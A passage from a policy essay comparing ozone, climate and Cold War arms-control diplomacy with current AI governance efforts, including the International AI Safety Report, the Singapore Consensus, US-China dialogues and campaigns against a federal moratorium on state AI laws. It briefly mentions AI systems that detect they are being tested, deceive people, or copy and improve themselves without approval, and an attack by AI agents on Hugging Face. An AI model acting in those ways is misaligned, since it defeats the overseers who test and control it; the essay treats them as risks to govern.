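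Grundmann first explains the difference by comparing the industries. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and they could sell the replacements. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, farms, factories and homes in every country, so many more people had reason to resist controls. Substitutes for CFCs were cheap and caused little disruption, whereas replacing fossil fuels looked very expensive in the 1990s. Solar power has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, and countries have built a lot of it without a stronger treaty. This also suggests that substitutes matter more than the wording of an assessment.

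The comparison shows that a panel can win the scientific argument without changing the balance of interests. It does not show that the IPCC failed, because climate policy might have been even weaker if people had worried about climate change without an IPCC. The European Union, for example, might have found its targets harder to defend.

Grundmann argues in *Ozone and climate* that ambitious policy does not need scientific consensus. The American spray-can ban supports this claim. He also thinks the IPCC's founders drew the wrong lesson from ozone and, by treating agreement as a condition for action, gave opponents a reason to demand more proof. But opponents of CFC controls had already demanded proof in 1975, so opponents of climate policy would probably have done the same anyway.

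### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared scientific review of advanced AI. Britain organised the review and Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The first full edition of the resulting International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. A team of more than thirty people wrote it, with a secretariat from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Some of the writers worked at outside groups, including Apollo Research, Epoch AI and GovAI. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly through society, was also on the team. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and research organisations such as RAND reviewed the draft.

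More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which also commented on the draft. The published list of nominating countries includes China and India but not the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

The writers had the final say over the text and no government could block a sentence, so the report is closer to Watson's ozone assessments than to the IPCC's. But because governments did not approve the text, a minister can ignore a finding she dislikes without contradicting herself.

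The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may get stuck with rules that don't work and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It sets out the evidence on both sides and leaves the choice to officials. Watson kept quiet about regulation for similar reasons, but Bengio, who chaired the report, has publicly called for a pause in AI development. A government that wants to dismiss the report can point to that call, even though the report does not include his views.

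The second edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. It drops the first edition's separate treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because a new UN panel would cover broader concerns. The narrower focus probably makes the report more useful to officials who work on frontier models. It also moves the report closer to the interests of the AI safety community, so it may lose some support among researchers who study present harms.

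AI also changes too quickly for an annual report to keep up. The February edition said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, METR estimated that agents had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person three hours. Ozone assessments came out years apart, but the chemistry did not change in the meantime. Bengio's team has published shorter updates between editions, but a minister who reads the main report in the autumn may badly underestimate what AI can do.

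British and Indian ministers wrote forewords praising the 2026 edition, so the report has their attention. Its clearest official uses are in other advisory documents. For example, the experts who advised Governor Newsom before he signed SB 53 cited the 2025 edition. Binding rules that would have been different without the report are much harder to find. The thresholds in American and European law date from 2023, before the first edition, and the White House turned back towards testing because of Claude Mythos.

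### The UN panel and the Singapore Consensus

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary for a meeting of governments, without prescribing policy. Countries with no leading AI company take part on the same terms as others, which addresses Bolin's concern about trust. But the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over American objections. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford had already warned in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that President Trump's remarks at the UN might jeopardize the panel's role.

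The UN panel therefore largely lacks the American support that the ozone assessments had. NASA paid for much of Watson's work, and the United States was pressing for a strong treaty. An AI assessment that Washington opposes could still inform other governments, but they have little direct power over American developers.

The Singapore Consensus is less ambitious and has attracted a wider range of companies. Singapore's government brought researchers together in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on which problems in AI safety most need research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Staff of two outside groups, the Future of Life Institute and the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, sat on the steering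 committee and helped write the text.

The contributors agree more on which questions to study than on the answers. The 2026 priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and safeguards that people can't remove from models with downloadable weights. The document also gives more attention to preparing society for AI failures, because prevention has not stopped a growing number of incidents. It describes itself as a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document".

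Rival companies can sign this list because it commits them to little. It describes research on managing risk as often in everyone's interest, but does not specify when a company should hold back a model. A government could use the list to decide which research to fund, but not to settle a dispute over a treaty.

### Whether the evidence is settled enough

Bommasani distinguishes between collecting evidence, which the International AI Safety Report does well, and forming a consensus, for which he thinks AI has no proper institution. The ozone assessors did both. They had one physical process to explain, and their models differed mainly in how large the losses would be. AI researchers have no common model of catastrophe to refine. They disagree about what goals future systems will have, how quickly those systems will improve and whether people will notice the danger in time.

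Ozone negotiators also had a common unit. They gave each chemical a weight for how much ozone it destroys compared with a standard CFC, called CFC-11, and then limited the weighted total. CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics, counts as 0.8. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 had a total of

1,000 × 1 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400 tonnes

The Montreal Protocol weighted each country's use of ozone-depleting chemicals by the damage each one does to the ozone layer. To halve its total, a country could cut whichever chemical was easier to replace. The nearest equivalent in AI is a compute threshold, but a trillion operations used on a harmless model count the same as a trillion used on a dangerous one.

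| | Ozone, 1987 | Climate, 1990s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Strong on the cause, weak on the amount | Strong on the cause, weak on the amount | Strong on rising abilities, weak on the chance of catastrophe |
| Who would have to change | Five main producers | Almost everyone | A few developers, mostly American and Chinese |
| Substitutes | Within reach and fairly cheap | Expensive | None for the most capable models |
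| Effect on rivalry between states | Small | Moderate | Large |

The main reason for optimism about AI is that a handful of developers could carry out an agreement, as the CFC producers did. But DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a chemical company, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI would be giving up its main product. Governments also see advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, and they did not see CFCs that way.

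A substitute in AI would be a model that is just as useful and that people can reliably control. Much of the research on the Singapore list aims to find one. The ozone case suggests that such research depends on what companies expect governments to do. Watson said that CFC producers stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and that this may have set the work back a decade. After the Montreal Protocol, they raced one another to find them. A firm date for safety requirements might therefore do more for research than another agreed list of priorities. But chemists knew roughly what they were looking for and AI researchers may not, so even unlimited funding might not produce a substitute in time.

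A panel could still settle narrower disputes. Researchers can measure whether a model finds security holes, whether it helps a novice with a dangerous experiment, and how often people get past its safeguards. Experts who disagree about extinction could agree on many of these results, as the ozone modellers agreed that chlorine reduced ozone while they argued about how much. A statement that left out the probability of catastrophe would disappoint many safety researchers but be harder to discredit. Benedick told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, and he thought that environmental groups later hurt their cause by overstating the near-term effects of climate change. An AI panel that endorsed a date for superintelligence would take a similar risk.

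Even if experts agreed on measurements, governments would also have to decide how much danger to accept. Congress did this for ozone in 1977, when it let regulators act on a reasonable expectation of harm. No American law sets a comparable standard for advanced AI, and legislators could write one before the experts agree.

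## Talks between scientists of rival states

A government that accepts a scientific panel's findings may still suspect that its rival wants a treaty only to hold it back. Scientists from the two countries can sometimes reduce that suspicion by talking to one another. They meet without authority to negotiate, discuss the problem in depth, and return home to leaders who know them. Diplomats call these meetings Track II dialogues and the official talks Track I.

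For such talks to influence policy, a scientist on one side needs an argument that serves both countries. A scientist on the other side has to come to believe it, often while their own government watches for disloyalty, and then get it to leaders who have not made up their minds. The best-known case in which all of this may have happened is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

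### Why a shield can be dangerous

Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. A group of American strategists came to believe that having them makes a country less safe, though most people would expect the opposite. A simple example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's. The victim could still fire 200 back, which would ruin the attacker, so neither side attacks. Then one country builds a defence that can stop 200 missiles. It can now escape retaliation by striking first, but if it waits, it may face all 1,000 missiles, far more than its defence can stop. If both countries have such defences, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

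The defence also feeds an arms race, because the threatened country's simplest and cheapest response is to build more missiles. With 2,000, it would have 400 left after an equally effective attack, and 200 of those would get past the defence. Its rival would then want more interceptors, and both would have spent a great deal to return to where they started.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces these ideas to an American epistemic community of physicists, economists and other strategists. Jerome Wiesner, one of its members, had worked on a government study that convinced him that nobody could really protect the American people in a nuclear war. Thomas Schelling, an economist, worked out how enemies could make each other safer by limiting their own weapons. Evangelista (2023) writes in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* that both men took part in a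 Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960, along with Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, who each later became national security adviser.

Adler describes the community as several factions that shared enough ground to oppose common rivals. It therefore managed with less unity than Haas's definition suggests, which is mildly encouraging for a field as divided as AI safety. Adler also stresses that the American government had to adopt the idea as its basis for negotiation, so the strategists needed influence at home before their argument could become a treaty.

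### From Pugwash to Moscow

The Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where the first one took place in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy with each other. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines whether the meetings changed Soviet policy. It draws mainly on *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's history of these networks of scientists.

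There is good evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after more informal meetings, he was sympathetic to it, and two American scientists who had met him before and after believed the meetings had changed his mind. A smaller Soviet-American study group grew out of Pugwash and allowed longer discussions. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), Jeremy Stone, later head of the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty.

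Soviet scientists could have read the argument for limits in American journals, but those articles were about what would suit America. In person, the Americans could explain why limits would suit the Soviet Union, answer objections, and try again at the next meeting. The Soviet scientists had also come to know them well enough to believe they were sincere.

The scientists could reach the country's leaders because some of them or their superiors knew Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the premier. Soviet surveillance may also have helped, as Moscow had hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda and monitored its delegates. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences while a Soviet military official argued against them, and the quarrel caught the leaders' attention. Evangelista thinks a delegate who worked for the KGB may also have reported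 the discussions.

In June 1967, at a summit in New Jersey, Kosygin still rejected the American case for limiting missile defences and insisted that defensive weapons were moral. Within a few years his government was pressing for a treaty to limit them. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. The two governments cut this to one site each in 1974.

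The last step, from the scientists to the leaders, is the hardest to document. Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed to the leaders directly, though Soviet secrecy would have hidden such appeals. Soviet officials began using the strategists' reasoning, but they may have been telling the Americans what they wanted to hear.

Evangelista found a September 1972 memo among the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant in the Pugwash meetings. It lists the ABM Treaty among six agreements that came out of Pugwash proposals. The memo was a draft for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Millionshchikov had good reason to tell his superiors that the meetings had been worthwhile.

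### Other reasons for the treaty

Soviet leaders could have wanted the treaty for reasons that had nothing to do with Pugwash.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow wanted to save money and improve relations | Brezhnev and Kosygin were eager for an arms agreement | Leaders who believed in missile defence would probably not have given it up for this |
| The defences did not work | Soviet projects had failed and internal reviews were gloomy | Some leaders may still have been hopeful |
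| American officials made the argument themselves | They did so before and during the talks | Kosygin rejected it in 1967 |
| Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador settled it privately | Their back channel broke a deadlock in May 1971 | By then Moscow already wanted to limit defences |

The back channel helps to explain when the two governments reached a deal and on what terms, but not why the Soviet Union had changed its position. The reason depends mostly on whether Soviet leaders still thought missile defences could work. If they no longer did, they would lose almost nothing by offering to limit them, and the scientists' argument was unnecessary. If they were still hopeful, they needed a reason to stop, which the scientists had supplied. Rani thinks the two possibilities are about equally likely.

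When a reader asked for clarity, Rani replied that Pugwash had probably contributed very significantly but was not strictly necessary, because the Soviet negotiators might have accepted limits that the Americans proposed. Combined with the even odds, this makes the chance of no treaty without Pugwash somewhat less than one half. Another reader pointed out that this fits poorly with the essay's conclusion that Track II talks can have "very large effects".

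A doctoral researcher who studies arms control raised a different problem, selection bias. If Rani chose Pugwash because it had succeeded, the case is weak evidence about ordinary dialogues. Rani agreed, but had wanted to learn how much such talks can achieve at their best, reasoning that a few big successes account for most of the benefit. A funder would still need to know how rare those successes are, and Rani did not try to count the dialogues that led to nothing.

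Rani thinks the treaty did little to slow the arms race directly, since neither country was about to build a nationwide defence and the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing. It mattered more as part of the first arms control agreement between the two countries alone, and it made later ones easier. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because, it said, nobody could verify a halt. Some American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviet Union could make an explosion look 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge cavern.

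von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, describe what three physicists on both sides did about this. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested that a private organisation could watch the test sites if governments would not. In May 1986 he and Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, held a workshop in Moscow for groups that might do it. A seismologist from the US Geological Survey came, but the administration was unlikely to let the agency take part. An international group of legislators would act only if Washington joined the halt. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, whose physicist Thomas Cochran had brought a plan for stations near both countries' test sites.

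Velikhov and the NRDC's chairman signed an agreement after a weekend of consultations. The American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, less than two months after the workshop. The speed mattered because many members of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, disliked the idea. When Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether it should go ahead, Velikhov recalled answering that the Americans were already there.

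In August the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. A congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop had worked on the measure. But the House had already urged test-ban talks that February, so many of its members needed little persuading. The Senate agreed six years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Soviet collapse was probably a stronger reason to stop testing than the seismic stations were. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992.

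The stations mattered more for politics than for detection. Seismometers in Norway, 4,000 km away, had already picked up a half-kiloton explosion at the same Soviet site in 1979. But opponents of a test ban had been able to say that Moscow would never let foreigners install instruments beside its test site, and now it had. Because the NRDC did not speak for the American government, it could show this without either side having to concede anything first.

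In 1989 Cochran and Velikhov tested American negotiators' claim that no instrument could tell a nuclear cruise missile from an ordinary one on a ship. Velikhov borrowed a Soviet cruiser for a day, and a helicopter carrying a neutron detector sensed the warhead on board from up to 70 metres away. The test answered the technical objection but did not lead to a verified limit. In 1990 the two governments only promised to deploy no more than 880 such missiles each.

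### Cooperation in the 1990s

The same network produced a clearer success as the Soviet Union collapsed. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, that his country dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov soon became Russia's minister, and his country made the deal with the United States. The deal used up 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, and supplied about half the fuel for American reactors over twenty years.

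The claim of influence is much stronger here than for the ABM Treaty, because the idea has a named author and a date, and its recipient had the power to act on it. Russia also earned about $17 billion, so Mikhailov did not have to win over colleagues who did not care about arms control.

Other joint work did not last. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, examines programmes that engaged Russian weapons scientists and linked American and Russian nuclear laboratories. In the confusion after 1991, scientists who already knew each other from the Cold War helped define what the two governments had in common. Their influence faded as the Russian scientists lost resources and bureaucratic interests widened the divisions among them.

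This fits Evangelista's view that Soviet scientists had influence because their leaders respected them and gave them access that American scientists had to compete for. The Russian partners lost much of their standing along with their funding. A dialogue therefore depends on its participants' standing at home, which foreign colleagues can do little to protect.

### Chinese and American researchers on AI

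The closest counterpart to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Western and Chinese scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell have taken part, as have two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan.

At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, the scientists asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification. A 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on keeping people in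 control of systems that might deceive them.

Unlike these public statements, the important conversations at Pugwash were private. Other AI dialogues are closer to that model. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes an informal network of them at think tanks and universities. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) says that R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, had spent seven years in one on AI and national security. But Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* includes a complaint that senior Western figures are increasingly hard to bring to talks with China.

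Evangelista asks whether Chinese leaders listen to scientists as Soviet leaders did, and whether they could act on advice that the security establishment opposed. There is some evidence that they listen to scientists on AI. Xue chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance. Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor of AI, lectured the Politburo on the subject, and at the session Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities. Before that, six months after the Beijing meeting, a Chinese standards committee had published a national framework that listed the possibility of people losing control of AI.

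None of this shows that the international meetings were the source. Chinese scientists had been reading the Western literature since the late 2010s. Similarly, some Soviet citizens had turned against missile defences without attending Pugwash. Because the party grants scientists their access, a Chinese scientist can probably warn of a danger more easily than oppose a policy.

### What the two governments did

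In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in unofficial talks had discussed the subject for several years. The United States had already adopted this rule for its own weapons in 2022, so only China's public agreement was new. If the talks had an effect, it was probably on the Chinese government.

Before Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, an American official told reporters that the leaders might discuss whether to open "a channel of communication on AI matters", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that the leaders then agreed to start talks on AI safety, but Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report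 that they discussed the idea without making it formal.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on 20 September that the dialogue now existed. He said the United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi then met in Washington without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

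Scientists had called for joint emergency preparation in Venice two years earlier, but their call may not have led to the dialogue. Officials could have copied the idea from the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and they had new reasons to worry, including Claude Mythos and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The dialogue also grew out of trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and finance officials are not usually the people AI safety researchers know best. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also links the dialogue to the trade talks.

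Bessent gave no details, so unofficial experts have a better chance of influencing them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who has taken part in Track II talks on AI, told Lim and Kok that the system would need named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. People who have debated for years what counts as an incident could save the negotiators a lot of time.

Even a well-designed hotline may go unanswered. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. American officials have also complained that Chinese officials often do not answer a military hotline between the two countries.

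China may want the dialogue for other reasons too. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Hass and Chan discuss Xi's wish to be seen as a leader in setting global rules for AI, and Sun has said that China hopes Washington will separate AI governance from efforts to contain Chinese technology. The talks may still be useful, since Moscow hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda and its scientists still learned something there.

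### What is harder about AI

Brezhnev could order his own institutes to stop building missile defences, but the most capable American AI models belong to private companies, which took no part in the September talks. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed system would do little to reduce competition because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. The US government also has less control over the American experts, many of whom work for the American companies or own shares in them. Even Dario Amodei, who wants slower development, believes a Chinese lead would be very dangerous.

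The two countries' positions also differ from those of the Cold War rivals. Evangelista lists rough parity in weapons and the cost of the arms race to a weaker Soviet economy among the conditions that helped Soviet and American scientists. China's economy is strong, and its best models are somewhat behind America's. A government that is catching up tends to see any limit as a way to keep it in second place. Chinese and American researchers are also in such frequent contact that a meeting between them is less notable and gives participants less new information to take to their leaders.

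The largest difference between talks on missile defence and talks on AI is that limits on AI are harder to verify. A nationwide missile defence needs huge radars, which satellites can see. When the Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, a location the ABM Treaty did not allow, American officials spotted it. In 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov let Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council bring members of Congress to see it, and the Soviet government later tore it down. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A finished model is also hard to track because it is a file that anyone with access can copy.

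Inspecting an AI model also gives away more than monitoring a nuclear test. A seismometer in Kazakhstan measured the size of an explosion but revealed little about how to build a bomb. An inspector who can question an AI model at length may learn enough to imitate it, and American agencies have accused Chinese companies of doing this through ordinary customer accounts. Even two American companies have found mutual testing difficult. According to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI came close this year to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models, which anyone can already use.

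A private group could still try the NRDC's approach by asking to monitor one data centre in each country. It would need permission from a company as well as a government, and researchers are still working out what instrument it should install.

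## Public campaigns and the industry opposition they meet

Campaigners try to influence leaders through the public, rather than in private as scientists in unofficial talks do. They try to change what newspapers cover and what voters worry about, expecting politicians who want to keep their seats to respond. A group that can't get a meeting with a minister can still run a campaign, but people may hear about a danger without worrying, or worry without changing their vote. Companies that oppose the campaign can also appeal to the public, usually with more money.

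### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory stopped, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. Members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act did cite the letter in April, when they called for a world summit on AI. Britain held one in November, but nobody has shown that the Europeans' request was the reason.

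In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It recommended no policy, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Rishi Sunak announced the British summit eight days after the statement appeared, but he had met the heads of the same three companies six days before it appeared. The statement probably made the summit easier to justify. It may have done more to let politicians voice such worries without ridicule, as it seems to have done in China.

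In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Prince Harry and the right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon. No government has adopted the ban. The range of signatories shows that the worry crosses party lines, but signing takes a celebrity almost no effort, so officials learn little from the list about who would fight for a law.

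### ControlAI in Westminster

Since late 2024, staff at the campaign group ControlAI have emailed British legislators, briefed them in person on the risk of human extinction from AI, and asked them to sign a short statement supporting binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. The statement begins by citing the 2023 open letter of warning from scientists and company heads. By May 2025 the group had briefed more than 70 legislators, few of whom had followed AI closely. By December, more than 100 legislators supported the campaign.

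The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, before ControlAI's campaign began. ControlAI was therefore asking ministers to keep a promise, which is easier for a Labour member to support than a new demand. But the government had still not published a bill when the hundredth supporter signed. The two Houses have more than 1,400 members, and most of the supporters have no say over what ministers put before Parliament. They can ask questions and propose amendments, which would matter if a bill appeared. So far the campaign has changed what some legislators know and are willing to say, but it has not changed any law.

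### Polls and joint letters

A group that commissions a poll chooses the questions, and their wording can change the results substantially. During the 2025 fight over a federal ban on state AI laws, Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* reported that more than four in five voters agreed with a statement opposing the ban. The statement described AI as exciting but risky and said America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Opponents of the ban writing in the magazine Compact reported a YouGov survey in which 55% opposed it, 18% supported it, and about a quarter had no opinion. Both polls found a majority against the ban, but a senator who saw only the first would have overestimated how settled public opinion was.

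Joint letters show officials that groups which usually disagree want the same thing. In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations on the left and right signed a letter asking the White House to publish its testing framework (Gold (2026), *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A month later the framework was still secret and Democrats in Congress were pressing for its release (Gold (2026), *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The letter got press coverage, but it may have done little to prompt the Democrats' interest, because they had already been asking questions.

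A week after that letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a similar coalition wrote to the Senate to ask for compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, not companies. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. On 29 September the companies made a voluntary commitment to the White House to hire outside auditors. Campaigners could call this a partial victory, though they had written to the Senate and the accord came from the president.

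### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

The campaigns' most striking success was defeating that federal ban. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. AP credits the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, who had proposed it the year before. By June the White House and Republican leaders in both chambers supported the moratorium.

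The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. According to Axios (2025), this backfired because opponents warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion programme, not just of the $500 million in new money. Researchers at the Institute for Law and AI made the legal case for this reading, and the conservative site The Daily Signal quoted them.

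The institute's researchers also drafted a private memo on 26 June, which they later published in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). The memo cannot be the source of the broadband argument, because Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had attacked the threat to the $42 billion a day earlier, according to her committee statement *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The institute's earlier commentary might have reached her staff, but they could also have read the bill themselves.

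On Sunday 29 June Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican opponent, to cut it to five years and exempt state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's rights over their name, likeness and voice. The last exemption mattered to Tennessee because its ELVIS Act protects musicians' voices. But the exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

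That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) published a commentary finding that the exemptions did not seem to protect the laws they were meant to protect. ARI called the clause a loophole that would catch even the ELVIS Act, and the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats included this objection in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. On Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying its language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. She and Cantwell proposed deleting the moratorium, and early on Tuesday the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

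The result was less certain than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to delete his own provision and, according to PBS, said the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group that opposed the moratorium, told Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that everyone had realised the moratorium didn't have the votes. After that, Republicans gained nothing by voting to keep it. If every Democrat voted to delete the moratorium, opponents needed four Republicans. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* had named Blackburn, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley as signatories of a letter against it and two more as worried, so the contest was over one or two votes.

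### Who can claim the moratorium's defeat

Nearly everyone who took part claimed credit.

| Claimant | What they did | Weakness of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Republican governors | 17 opposed the moratorium | Blackburn made her deal after they had spoken out |
| Child-safety groups | Petitions, a poll, objections to the deal | Hard to separate from everyone else's objections |
| Mike Davis and Steve Bannon | Sent listeners to call senators on the last day; Davis texted Trump | Davis is the main witness |
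| Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group | Organised over 140 groups and 100,000 messages | Its natural allies were Democrats, who already agreed |
| ARI | Organised 130 groups and 260 state legislators | Its coalition probably overlapped with the others |

Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders called the vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors" (WPLN). Davis told the *Washington Post* that on Monday morning, before his group and Bannon's show acted, the tech companies had the moratorium "in the bag" (The Dallas Express). Demand Progress (2025) and ARI published their own totals of signatures and supporters.

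The governors and state attorneys general, from both parties, probably did the most to make opposition to the moratorium respectable among Republicans. Without them, a Republican senator who voted against it would have been siding mainly with Democrats and campaigners. Blackburn cited them in an essay after the vote, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. She had good political reasons to prefer them as allies over a progressive group, so her account is only moderate evidence of who persuaded her.

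The governors' statements can't explain why Blackburn changed her mind on Monday, because they came before she made the deal. Something changed it between Sunday night and Monday night, most likely the calls from Bannon's side or the objections to the loophole. Her stated reason matches the objections, which child-safety groups and AI policy groups were making at the same time. The institute's commentary appeared early enough to influence her, but nobody has shown that her office read it, and she could have heard the same complaint from Common Sense Media or from musicians in Nashville.

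Fear of catastrophe played little visible part in the fight over the moratorium. In a joint letter to senators, ARI, the youth group Encode and Common Sense Media argued from the needs of families, children and creators. The AI policy groups seem to have contributed organisation and close legal reading to a coalition whose appeal came from other issues. In James Sebenius's terms, they joined a winning coalition instead of building one. The moratorium would probably have been in trouble without them, but the contest was close enough that their help could have mattered.

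Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University's Maxwell School, suggested instead that the White House wanted the whole bill by 4 July and may have been willing to give up the moratorium to get it. AP reports that Davis had urged Trump to stay neutral, and that the White House accepted the Senate's version afterwards. The deadline helps explain why Trump let the moratorium go, but he would not have had to choose between them if Blackburn had accepted the deal.

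The victory was also not final. A second attempt in Congress failed later in 2025 (NOTUS), and that December Trump signed an order telling his administration to list state AI laws for the attorney general to challenge. Under the order, states that kept such laws could lose access to broadband funding, the same threat Cruz had tried to write into law. An order can't cancel a state's laws as a statute could, so the campaign did block the stronger measure.

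### Leading the Future and Public First

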